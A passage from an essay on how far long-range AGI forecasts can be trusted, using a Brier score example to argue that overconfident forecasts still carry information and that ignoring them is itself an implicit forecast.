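AI Impacts guesses that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence. Forecasters looking 25 years ahead beat simple rules on both subjects Tetlock studied, and forecasts about information technology have held up well for three decades.

A forecast can also contain information even when its numbers are wrong. Imagine 200 questions about events 40 years away. A group gives 30 percent to half of them and 60 percent to the other half. In the end, 40 of the first hundred events happen and 50 of the second. The group was overconfident, but it did pick out the more likely events. The Brier scores compare its answers with two alternatives:

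| Probabilities given to the two halves | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | 0.255 |
| 45% for everything | 0.248 |
| 40% and 50% | 0.245 |

The group's forecasts, as stated, are worse than giving every event the same 45 percent probability, but moving them closer together makes them better than that. If long-range AGI forecasts are like this, we should neither accept the numbers unadjusted nor discard them.

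A government that ignores these forecasts and plans for 2065 as though AGI won't exist is in effect giving AGI by then a probability near zero. That is also a forecast, and the government has no better track record to support it than the experts have for theirs.

It is hard to know which way to adjust an AGI forecast, because AGI has no overall frequency like the 45 percent for the events in the example. Someone who starts from Davidson's model, which gives about 10 percent by 2065, will lower a forecast of 30 percent, while someone who treats complete ignorance as a 50 percent chance will raise it.
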